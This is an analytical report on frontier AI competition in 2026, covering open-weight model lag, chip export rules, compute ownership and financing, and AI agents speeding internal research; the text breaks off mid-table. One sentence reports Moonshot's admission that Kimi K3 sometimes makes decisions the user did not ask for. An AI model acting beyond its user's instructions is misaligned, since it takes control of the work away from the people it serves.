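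Moonshot also reworked its training software so that extra computation would produce consistent gains, and it widened the range of tasks. As with Composer 1.5, the improvement therefore can't be credited to computation alone. But it shows that three months of further training on an existing base can be enough to catch up with a newer model from a much richer company.

K3.1 Pro is also wordy. It generated 150 million tokens during the index tests, against a median of 87 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It cost $2.11 per task, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. K3 had cost $3 and $15 per million. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot didn't sell K3 as a discount substitute, as DeepSeek had with R1.

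### How many months behind?

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps older and newer models on a common scale.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
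| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

Moonshot's lag fell from 95 days with K3 to 64 with K3.1 Pro. But Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, so the smallest lag in the table fell by only a week in over two years.

The lag is smallest on release day and grows by a day every day until the next open release. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind on 23 October, when customers could first use it through Moonshot's own service, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap between developers larger.

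Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index, and another Epoch AI estimate, apparently for an earlier period, is three months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work, because developers can't tune a model to a test they have never seen.

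Extrapolating the lag from a single index can be very misleading. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and got a forecast of zero lag on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin didn't trust the forecast. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has the best evidence that the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. In its analysis of METR's measurements, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates held, open models would close their present lag of 4.4 months in under a year. Overall, the evidence suggests that Moonshot has recently gained ground, while open models in general have stayed about three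 to five months behind on public benchmarks.

### A wider gap on long tasks

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. Suppose a task requires 100 steps and an agent can't repair its mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 13%. A benchmark of short tasks would barely separate the two agents.

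K3 also trailed the leading American models in a long, multi-step security exercise described in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5. It completed the exercise once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. Earlier Kimi models also did worse in live use than their benchmark scores suggested. In timed games of Risk, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) found that Kimi performed somewhat worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was 10 to 13 months older than Kimi K2.6.

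Moonshot's own coding results are much better:

| | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
| SWE-Marathon | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |

K3 came first on SWE-Marathon, the benchmark with the longest tasks, but that result deserves little weight. Opus 4.8 scored 40.0 in Moonshot's comparison and 26.0 in SpaceXAI's, a 14-point difference that is twice K3's lead over Fable 5. K3's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is equivalent to less than one project.

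Moonshot admits to a noticeable gap in user experience between K3 and the two leading closed models. K3 sometimes makes decisions that the user didn't ask for, which Moonshot attributes to training on long, hard tasks. Its output can also become unstable if the harness doesn't return all of its earlier reasoning. Such problems are easier to find and fix with many customers, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that training on user feedback will become an area closed laboratories can dominate. Cursor's experience suggests the same, although Moonshot also has coding customers.

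### Chips in other countries

Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, describes K3 as approaching the best American systems despite comparatively limited computing resources, though nobody outside Moonshot knows how limited those resources were. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using more of these chips in Thailand, probably for training. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

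If Kratsios is right, Moonshot used the same generation of chips that trained Beam and Grok 4.5, so K3 doesn't show that a company can reach the frontier without the best hardware. The efficiency gains would still be real. The scale of the accusation is also plausible, because the pretraining estimate implies that a few thousand chips would be enough for the main run, and a company can rent that many in one data centre.

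Renting chips abroad has since become harder. Before 19 November 2026, Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. A US rule that took effect that day requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to chips abroad entirely.

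A longer wait between releases has a direct effect on the lag. If a model is *L* months behind at release and the next one arrives *T* months later, then

*average lag* = *L* + *T*/2

If *L* is two months, lengthening *T* from six months to twelve raises the average lag from five months to eight, and the lag just before each new release from eight months to fourteen. A lag that long would count as a durable advantage over Moonshot, but not necessarily over all open developers, because others would release models in between, including American companies that the rule doesn't restrict.

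Moonshot's reported expectation that losing access to chips would slow it down is also the best evidence that it has a compute bottleneck. If better methods could easily replace the chips, Moonshot wouldn't expect to slow down so much. But the sources are anonymous, and they describe a complete loss of access, which a licensing rule may not cause. Moonshot may also be preparing to use other hardware. It chose number formats for K3 that work on many kinds of chip, and it tested K3's ability to write fast code for chips from a supplier other than Nvidia.

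### The dispute over distillation

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. He said the company used an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Researchers quickly replied that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

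The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. By Raschka's count of days, Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, about five weeks before Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. That is far too short to design and pretrain a model of this size, but long enough to collect demonstrations and use them near the end of training. Kratsios's accusation also covered American models in general, some of which had been available for much longer.

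K3's originality doesn't settle the question either. A developer can't get a new kind of attention from another model's answers, but it can invent a better architecture and still copy a rival's behaviour during fine-tuning. SERA's results suggest that such copying works less well when the teacher model's reasoning is hidden, and that the student model rarely surpasses its teacher. Distillation could therefore have saved Moonshot some expensive reinforcement learning, but it probably doesn't explain most of K3's performance.

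Outsiders cannot tell how much K3 depended on American models without seeing the training records. Better protection against distillation would slow Moonshot down only to the extent that K3 depended on those models. Restricting chips would affect every stage of development, including the experiments to find further ways to save computation.

### When a cheaper agent is good enough

An open-weight model can be useful without matching the best closed model. Interconnects describes a trade-off between the value of the most capable model and the large savings possible once an open model can do a given task. Amazon released the weights of one such model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). K3.1 Pro was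 ahead of Ergo on two coding tests.

If automatic tests catch every failure, Ergo is an easy choice for the first attempt. Suppose Opus costs $1 per task and Ergo costs 10 cents. A company that tries Ergo first and uses Opus for the 35% of tasks that Ergo fails pays an average of 45 cents per task. It also solves at least as many tasks as it would with Opus alone, provided Ergo's failed attempts don't make Opus do worse on those tasks.

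The choice is harder when a person has to find and repair the failures. Let *C* be the cost of an Opus attempt and *F* the cost of a failure. Ergo is cheaper overall if

0.1*C* + 0.35*F* < *C* + 0.15*F*

which simplifies to *F* < 4.5*C*. On CursorBench 4.0, Opus 5.5 cost $13.43 per task at its highest setting. If Ergo's success rate and discount were the same there, it would be the better choice as long as a failure cost less than about $60, or half an hour of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. That is plausible for routine bug fixes with good tests. A hidden mistake in a large project can easily take a day to find, and then Opus is worth the extra $12.

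## Anthropic and OpenAI: does the most computing power secure the lead?

For most of 2026, the best coding agent available came from either Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies were also adding computing capacity faster than the industry as a whole. If capacity explains their lead, the developer with the most capacity should have the best agent, and rivals should struggle to catch up.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

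Anthropic and OpenAI own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five developers used, whoever owned the chips. It uses the developers' own figures for electrical power where these exist, and otherwise financial filings, analysts' estimates and studies of large data centres. The last column below compares each estimate with the total capacity of all the chips then running, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at roughly 16 million H100-equivalents.

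| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

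Google DeepMind used about a third of the computing power Google owned. Much of the rest went to Google's cloud customers and recommender systems. The ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have had more computing power than OpenAI.

Only forecasts and spending figures are available for late 2026. OpenAI ended 2025 with data centres that could draw 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a memo in which OpenAI forecast only 3 to 4 gigawatts for Anthropic. But OpenAI was trying to impress investors, and it sent the memo before Anthropic began renting computing power from SpaceX.

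Anthropic seems to have closed much of the gap, judging by spending. Its cloud bill in 2025 was a little over 40% of OpenAI's. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Sacra. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion for the year, or $12.5 billion in an average quarter, so Anthropic spent roughly 80% of that average. OpenAI probably still had more capacity, especially since Anthropic was paying high prices for some of its own.

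Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026) that the two companies are getting about a third of the computing capacity coming online in 2026. They began the year with about 18% of the world's capacity. If world capacity tripled during the year and they got a third of the increase, they would end the year with about 28%.

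### Serving customers, experiments and final runs

A developer has to divide its chips among serving customers, running experiments and doing the final training runs of the models it releases. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research computation for experiments. More recent figures combine experiments and final runs as research. OpenAI used more of its capacity for research than for serving customers in 2024, and divided it about evenly between the two in 2025.

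Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computation for research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers. In the first half of 2026, its computing and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*), and serving customers cost $2.4 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If the full $8.945 billion was for computation, the share spent on serving customers fell from 40% to 27%, even though revenue was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier. The actual drop may be smaller, because the accounts may list the cost of free use under another heading.

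That leaves about $6.5 billion, most of it presumably for research. Pretraining a model of Grok 4.5's size would cost around $25 million by the estimate in the SpaceX section, so $6.5 billion would pay for about 260 such runs. Anthropic's largest models probably cost several times more to pretrain, and reinforcement learning adds to that, but final runs are probably still a small part of the total. Much of a large cluster's value comes from letting its owner test more ideas.

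More customers can mean fewer chips for research. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 46% more computing capacity than Anthropic. If half of OpenAI's capacity and 60% of Anthropic's went to research, OpenAI's lead in research capacity was only about 22%.

### The case for lasting concentration

Patel's argument starts with how much each company can earn from a chip. A megawatt of AI capacity costs about $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. This margin is recent; when OpenAI served GPT-4 on an older generation of Nvidia chips, customers paid less than the computation cost.

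Suppose a smaller developer earns $18 million per megawatt. If a shortage raises the price to $20 million per megawatt, the developer has to stop buying, while a company that earns $50 million still has $30 million left over. The company that earns the most per chip can outbid the others and use the chips to help build a better agent.

The $50 million is a peak, however. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.08 times its total spending on computation, including computation for research. At Patel's prices, that is an average revenue of $21 million to $31 million per megawatt. The extra capacity may earn more than this average if it serves waiting customers, or less if it goes to experiments that may never pay off.

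Economies of scale strengthen the argument, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. Suppose two companies each spend $2 billion training equally good agents. Both charge $1 per task and spend 50 cents on the computation to carry it out.

| | Larger company | Smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks sold | 10 billion | 2 billion |
| Training cost per task | $0.20 | $1.00 |
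| Total cost per task | $0.70 | $1.50 |
| Profit or loss | $3 billion profit | $1 billion loss |
| Largest training budget that breaks even | $5 billion | $1 billion |

The last row follows from

*F* = *n*(*p* − *c*)

where *F* is the largest training budget a company can recover, *n* is the number of tasks it sells, *p* is the price of a task and *c* is the cost of carrying it out. The smaller company can avoid a loss only by halving its training budget, which would probably make its agent worse and cost it customers.

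Serving customers offers smaller economies of scale, because handling more requests at once stops improving efficiency past a certain point. In a model from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 Nvidia chips handling requests of moderate length reaches that point at about 870 simultaneous users, a number even a small developer can reach.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computation, which improves the AI further. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Such fast growth makes the loop more plausible.

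OpenAI started the year with more computing capacity than Anthropic and more than twice the revenue, so the loop should have favoured it. But by the end of July, Anthropic's revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion, while OpenAI's was just over $40 billion. Anthropic counts the full price of tokens sold through cloud platforms, whereas OpenAI counts only its share, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

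One explanation You and Bye consider is that coding agents became good enough for much wider use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic built that model with less computation than OpenAI had and got most of its extra chips afterwards, so in this case the better product came before the added computing power. The loop may still make it hard for smaller companies to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI.

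### A shortage of tokens

Outbidding rivals matters most when chips are scarce. To find out how scarce they are, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. These 3.4 million chips made up about 40% of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025.

The calculation works like Erdil's formula in the first section. Epoch AI adjusted the results to fit 111 test runs on real chips, which achieved only 65% of their peak speed in arithmetic and 30% in moving data. Generating 1,000 tokens per request, the chips could produce:

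| Text the model reads per request | Tokens generated per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Coding agents often work with long contexts, where capacity is lowest. Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second by extrapolating from the heavy token use at Apple and Meta to all programmers who use AI daily. Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand appeared to be growing about tenfold, judging by the number of tokens that Google and the whole industry processed.

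If supply starts at *S* and demand at *D*, demand catches up after

*t* = log(*S* / *D*) / log(10 / 3.4) years

At 25,000 tokens per request, the estimate ranges from four and a half months to just over three years. Counting the other 60% of the world's chips as equally useful would add about ten months to both figures. The growth rates make a shortage likely but don't narrow down its timing much.

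Supply has since grown faster than that. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity for serving agents had grown 4.6-fold over a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. More efficient serving can therefore delay a shortage, but if demand kept rising tenfold, it would still outgrow supply.

Users of coding products were running into limits by spring 2026. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled between January and March, partly because of coding tools. Anthropic changed its terms to discourage heavy use at peak hours. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes developers' complaints about usage limits and blocked third-party tools. Anthropic's service also became less reliable. Alderson, in *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, recorded 30-day uptime of 99.68% for Claude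 Code and 98.92% for the Claude website, or about two and eight hours of downtime.

OpenAI had more capacity but was short of it too. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that it could not pursue every opportunity because it lacked processing power. In its memo to investors, OpenAI called computation "a product constraint", according to The Edge Singapore.

Rental prices for GPUs rose by about 30% in early 2026, but developers didn't simply pass the increase on to customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that discounts and lower prices for new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Competition was apparently strong enough to push prices down even when capacity was scarce, so developers rationed capacity partly through usage limits instead of higher prices. Customers' bills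 could still rise because agents used so many tokens per task.

The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its computing costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72, mainly because of about $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, according to Sacra. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan also lists $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would still have made an operating profit.

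One weakness in the outbidding argument is that a company raises its own costs when it outbids everyone. Some of the money the company would otherwise have spent on research goes to the owners of the chips.

### Borrowing to build

The largest developers plan to build far more computing capacity than their current profits could pay for. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined whether a lack of money would stop them by tracing the debt behind a plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion.

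About $34.5 billion of this is for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange for the chips to be sold. Broadcom would then cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

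Lenders charged 5.75% interest on $24 billion, the largest part of the supported debt, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without support. The lower rate saves about $660 million a year in interest on the $24 billion. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that saving, because the lenders charging the lower rate also get their money back first.

Another $15.2 billion is for five data centres with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. Google has promised to cover some of those lenders' losses if the company renting the buildings for Anthropic stops paying. Google competes with Anthropic, but it also profits when more of its chips go into use.

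Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. One company's experience in a very good year for AI revenue is limited evidence, but the lenders arranged much of the money before Anthropic's sales rose sharply. Building the sites can be harder than paying for them. OpenAI planned to add almost a gigawatt to its 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) reports that financing was in place, but operational and financial problems ended the expansion.

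The longer-term risk is that customers won't buy enough to cover the bills. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments falls due in the year after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year, so it must keep growing or draw on its $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Customers had only about $10.8 billion of contracted work outstanding with Anthropic in June. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that month that companies were beginning to balk at the cost of AI.

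Anthropic had well under OpenAI's computing capacity when it took out its loans, and its suppliers backed it because they wanted to sell chips. Another developer with fast-growing sales could probably borrow in the same way, but one with few customers could not.

### Renting, switching and falling behind

Anthropic closed much of the spending gap with OpenAI almost entirely by renting. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. OpenAI depends on suppliers too. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculates that nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft.

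Rivals can therefore catch up more easily in rented capacity than in factories or data centres. But in a shortage, the first company to sign a long lease can shut others out. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that SpaceX's deals with Anthropic, which began with Colossus 1, now cover up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Anthropic has also spent years on software that moves work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which gives it more places to rent from than a rival that can use only one kind of chip.

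Anthropic is also vulnerable, because its three main cloud suppliers sell competing AI products and could keep more chips for themselves. It has started leasing dedicated data centres to reduce this dependence, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years.

Customers are easier to take from a rival than chips are. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can reduce their use or leave with little notice. Kahn notes that Anthropic has been offering discounts to those that commit to several years. Methods also spread quickly, as the short lag of open-weight models shows, so a customer who leaves often has a good alternative.

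In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 76% more on computation than in the previous quarter, but its revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models lost ground to OpenAI's, as users disliked several versions of Opus and liked GPT-6 Astra. Seasonal demand may also have contributed. The extra chips didn't protect Anthropic's lead that quarter, but they may have come too late to do so, since it takes months to turn new capacity into a better model.

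Other developers with a lot of computing power have done worse. At the end of 2025, Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented. Meta's AI laboratory used less than half of them, but that was still about 84% as much computing power as Anthropic had. In May 2026, Epoch AI described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. Meta had made frontier models a priority only in late 2025, so it had had little time to get results from its chips.

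Google DeepMind is a better counterexample. It probably had more capacity than Anthropic and had been building frontier models for years, yet Epoch AI placed it behind Anthropic and OpenAI in agentic coding. Together with xAI's experience before it joined forces with Cursor, this is strong evidence that a large cluster isn't enough to secure the lead, but weaker evidence about whether a developer can lead without one.

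### One leader or two?

Results in earlier sections show that the lead in coding changed hands. How often it did depends on the benchmark, and no single benchmark covers both 2025 and 2026. On Artificial Analysis's coding index, Anthropic's models were ahead of OpenAI's in May and early July 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken first place by 17 July. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 led CursorBench.

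OpenAI had the most computing power at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's central estimate, but it didn't keep the lead in coding agents throughout 2026. This is evidence against the idea that having the most computing power secures a lasting lead.

It is more plausible that Anthropic and OpenAI share the lead, since one or the other was at the top in each of those comparisons, though rivals came close. In August, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 was within two points of the best model on a broader index, and in October, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra on that index. The gaps were larger on some long coding tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have stayed ahead by releasing new models before others could catch up with the old ones, which takes a steady supply of computation.

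Their share of the world's chips could make this harder to challenge. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's capacity triples. Their share after *t* years is

*share* = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

This doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to hold more than half of total capacity by 2028. If they got only a third of new capacity, their share of the total could never rise above a third, so the forecast requires them to start getting more than half of what the industry builds.

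Anthropic and OpenAI can't keep growing faster than the industry forever. Epoch AI calculates that once they have absorbed most of the available capacity, continuing to quadruple their computing power would require the world to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027. That would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Otherwise both companies would have to slow to the pace at which the industry can make chips.

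By then, a new competitor might find very little left to rent. Google would be less constrained, because it owns a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity and could take back the part it leases to Anthropic.

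## OpenAI's research agents: can software work compound a lead?

OpenAI's chips did not keep it ahead throughout 2026, but the agents that run on them might keep it ahead later. Building a new model is largely software work, so the developer with the best coding agents can use them to build better ones and pull further ahead with each generation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as an AI system that designs its own successor, but only "given enough compute".

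The argument holds only if agents can do a useful share of research and progress speeds up when research labour grows but the number of chips doesn't. There is much better evidence about the first condition than the second.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. In October, without human intervention, they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

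OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, explains the method behind an earlier set of figures. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with no clear outcome, which probably tilts the figures towards work such as repairing a broken program, where success is easy to see, and away from deciding which idea deserves a large experiment. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. At that time, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

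Success rates vary widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. The average can therefore rise without any improvement in the agents if the mix of tasks changes. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, raising the share of monitoring from 10% to 40% would lift the overall success rate from 30% to 47%. The mix did change during 2026, and monitoring was among the uses that grew most up to August, so some of the rise from 23% to 46% may reflect better choices about what to delegate.

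The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, about four times the August figure, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, $2,400 would rent 50 chips around the clock, though serving its own staff surely costs OpenAI less than the list price. Each day, a researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, but researchers complained about "AI slop" and poor judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said OpenAI's Codex helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra.

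OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Survey answers like these are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, recalls an experiment in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

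### Code written and research led

Anthropic reports a much higher figure for code. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Anthropic's figure for research as a whole is far lower. According to an index in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and documents, then sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and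 a separate Claude model rated AI's role from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement). "Leading" is level 4, where Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt and a person supervises. None of the work reached level 5.

Anthropic's 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic's index includes research that nobody hands to an agent and weights work by the time people would spend on it, while OpenAI counts successes among the tasks researchers chose to delegate. Anthropic's index also depends on Claude's judgement of its own role.

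Both companies' figures show a rapid change in how researchers work. They are weaker evidence of how fast models improve, because faster coding moves the delay to other stages of the work. The Decoder reported that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic by June.

### From more code to faster progress

Kwa tried to work out what extra code is worth, using an earlier figure from Anthropic of eight times as much code per contributor as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and AI speeds up nothing else, the simplest model gives

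*U* = *M*^β

where *M* is the increase in code and *U* is the increase in a researcher's total output. With β at one half, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, since AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code and may write longer programs for the same job.

At *M* = 8, the model gives 2.75 to 2.91 times the output. By mathematical coincidence, this result barely depends on how well extra code can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work. At the newer figure of 45, the same range of assumptions gives 3.7 to 12 times the output, so the estimate is less informative. The filing may also count code differently.

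A researcher who gets 2.5 times as much done doesn't make the whole company 2.5 times as fast. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*speed-up* = *labour*^0.55 × *computation*^0.45

With the same chips, 2.5 times the labour makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take 3.5 times the labour.

An outside estimate is close to this. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, so AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

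The agreement is partly luck. METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the benchmark tasks are well specified, unlike much real research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. Agents therefore probably speed up research, at least while the company's supply of chips is also growing.

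### Experiments still need chips

An agent can write a new training method in minutes, but the developer still has to test whether it works. In Meta's study, each test of one ScaleRL option took 16,000 GPU-hours, or about two and a half days on 256 chips. If agents proposed a hundred options, testing them all at that scale would take 1.6 million GPU-hours.

In its September report, OpenAI calls computation a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also gained a lot of computing capacity since 2025, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to agents.

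An unplanned test the same month showed how strong demand for GPUs was among OpenAI's researchers. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the following week the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models quickly enough to offset about 85% of that drop. These figures imply that total GPU use in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. A full cluster doesn't prove that compute was a bottleneck, but OpenAI clearly had few GPUs sitting idle for lack of ideas.

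Economists use a production function to describe how two inputs combine:

*Y* = (0.5*K*^ρ + 0.5*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is the computation available for experiments, *L* is research labour by people or agents, and *Y* is research output. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. A more common measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits the value of the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes √(*KL*).

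With *K* fixed at 1, more labour has these effects:

| Labour *L* | Output if ρ = −1 (complements) | Output as ρ approaches 0 | Output if ρ = 0.5 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
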